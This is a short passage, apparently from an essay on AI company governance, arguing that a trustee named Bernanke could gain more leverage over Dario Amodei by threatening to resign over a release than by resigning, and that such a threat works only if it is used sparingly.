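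Threatening to resign could therefore be more useful than resigning. If Bernanke told Dario Amodei in private that he would leave over a particular release, Amodei could still delay the release and avoid the damage of a resignation, and Bernanke would keep his seat. Most people could not make such a threat work, because the company could replace them with little embarrassment, but Bernanke could if Amodei believed him. He would be more convincing if he had already put his objection in writing and another trustee was ready to leave with him.

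If Bernanke threatened to resign over every disagreement, executives would soon stop believing him and might begin to hope he would leave. He would have to save the threat for a decision he thought was worth losing his seat over.
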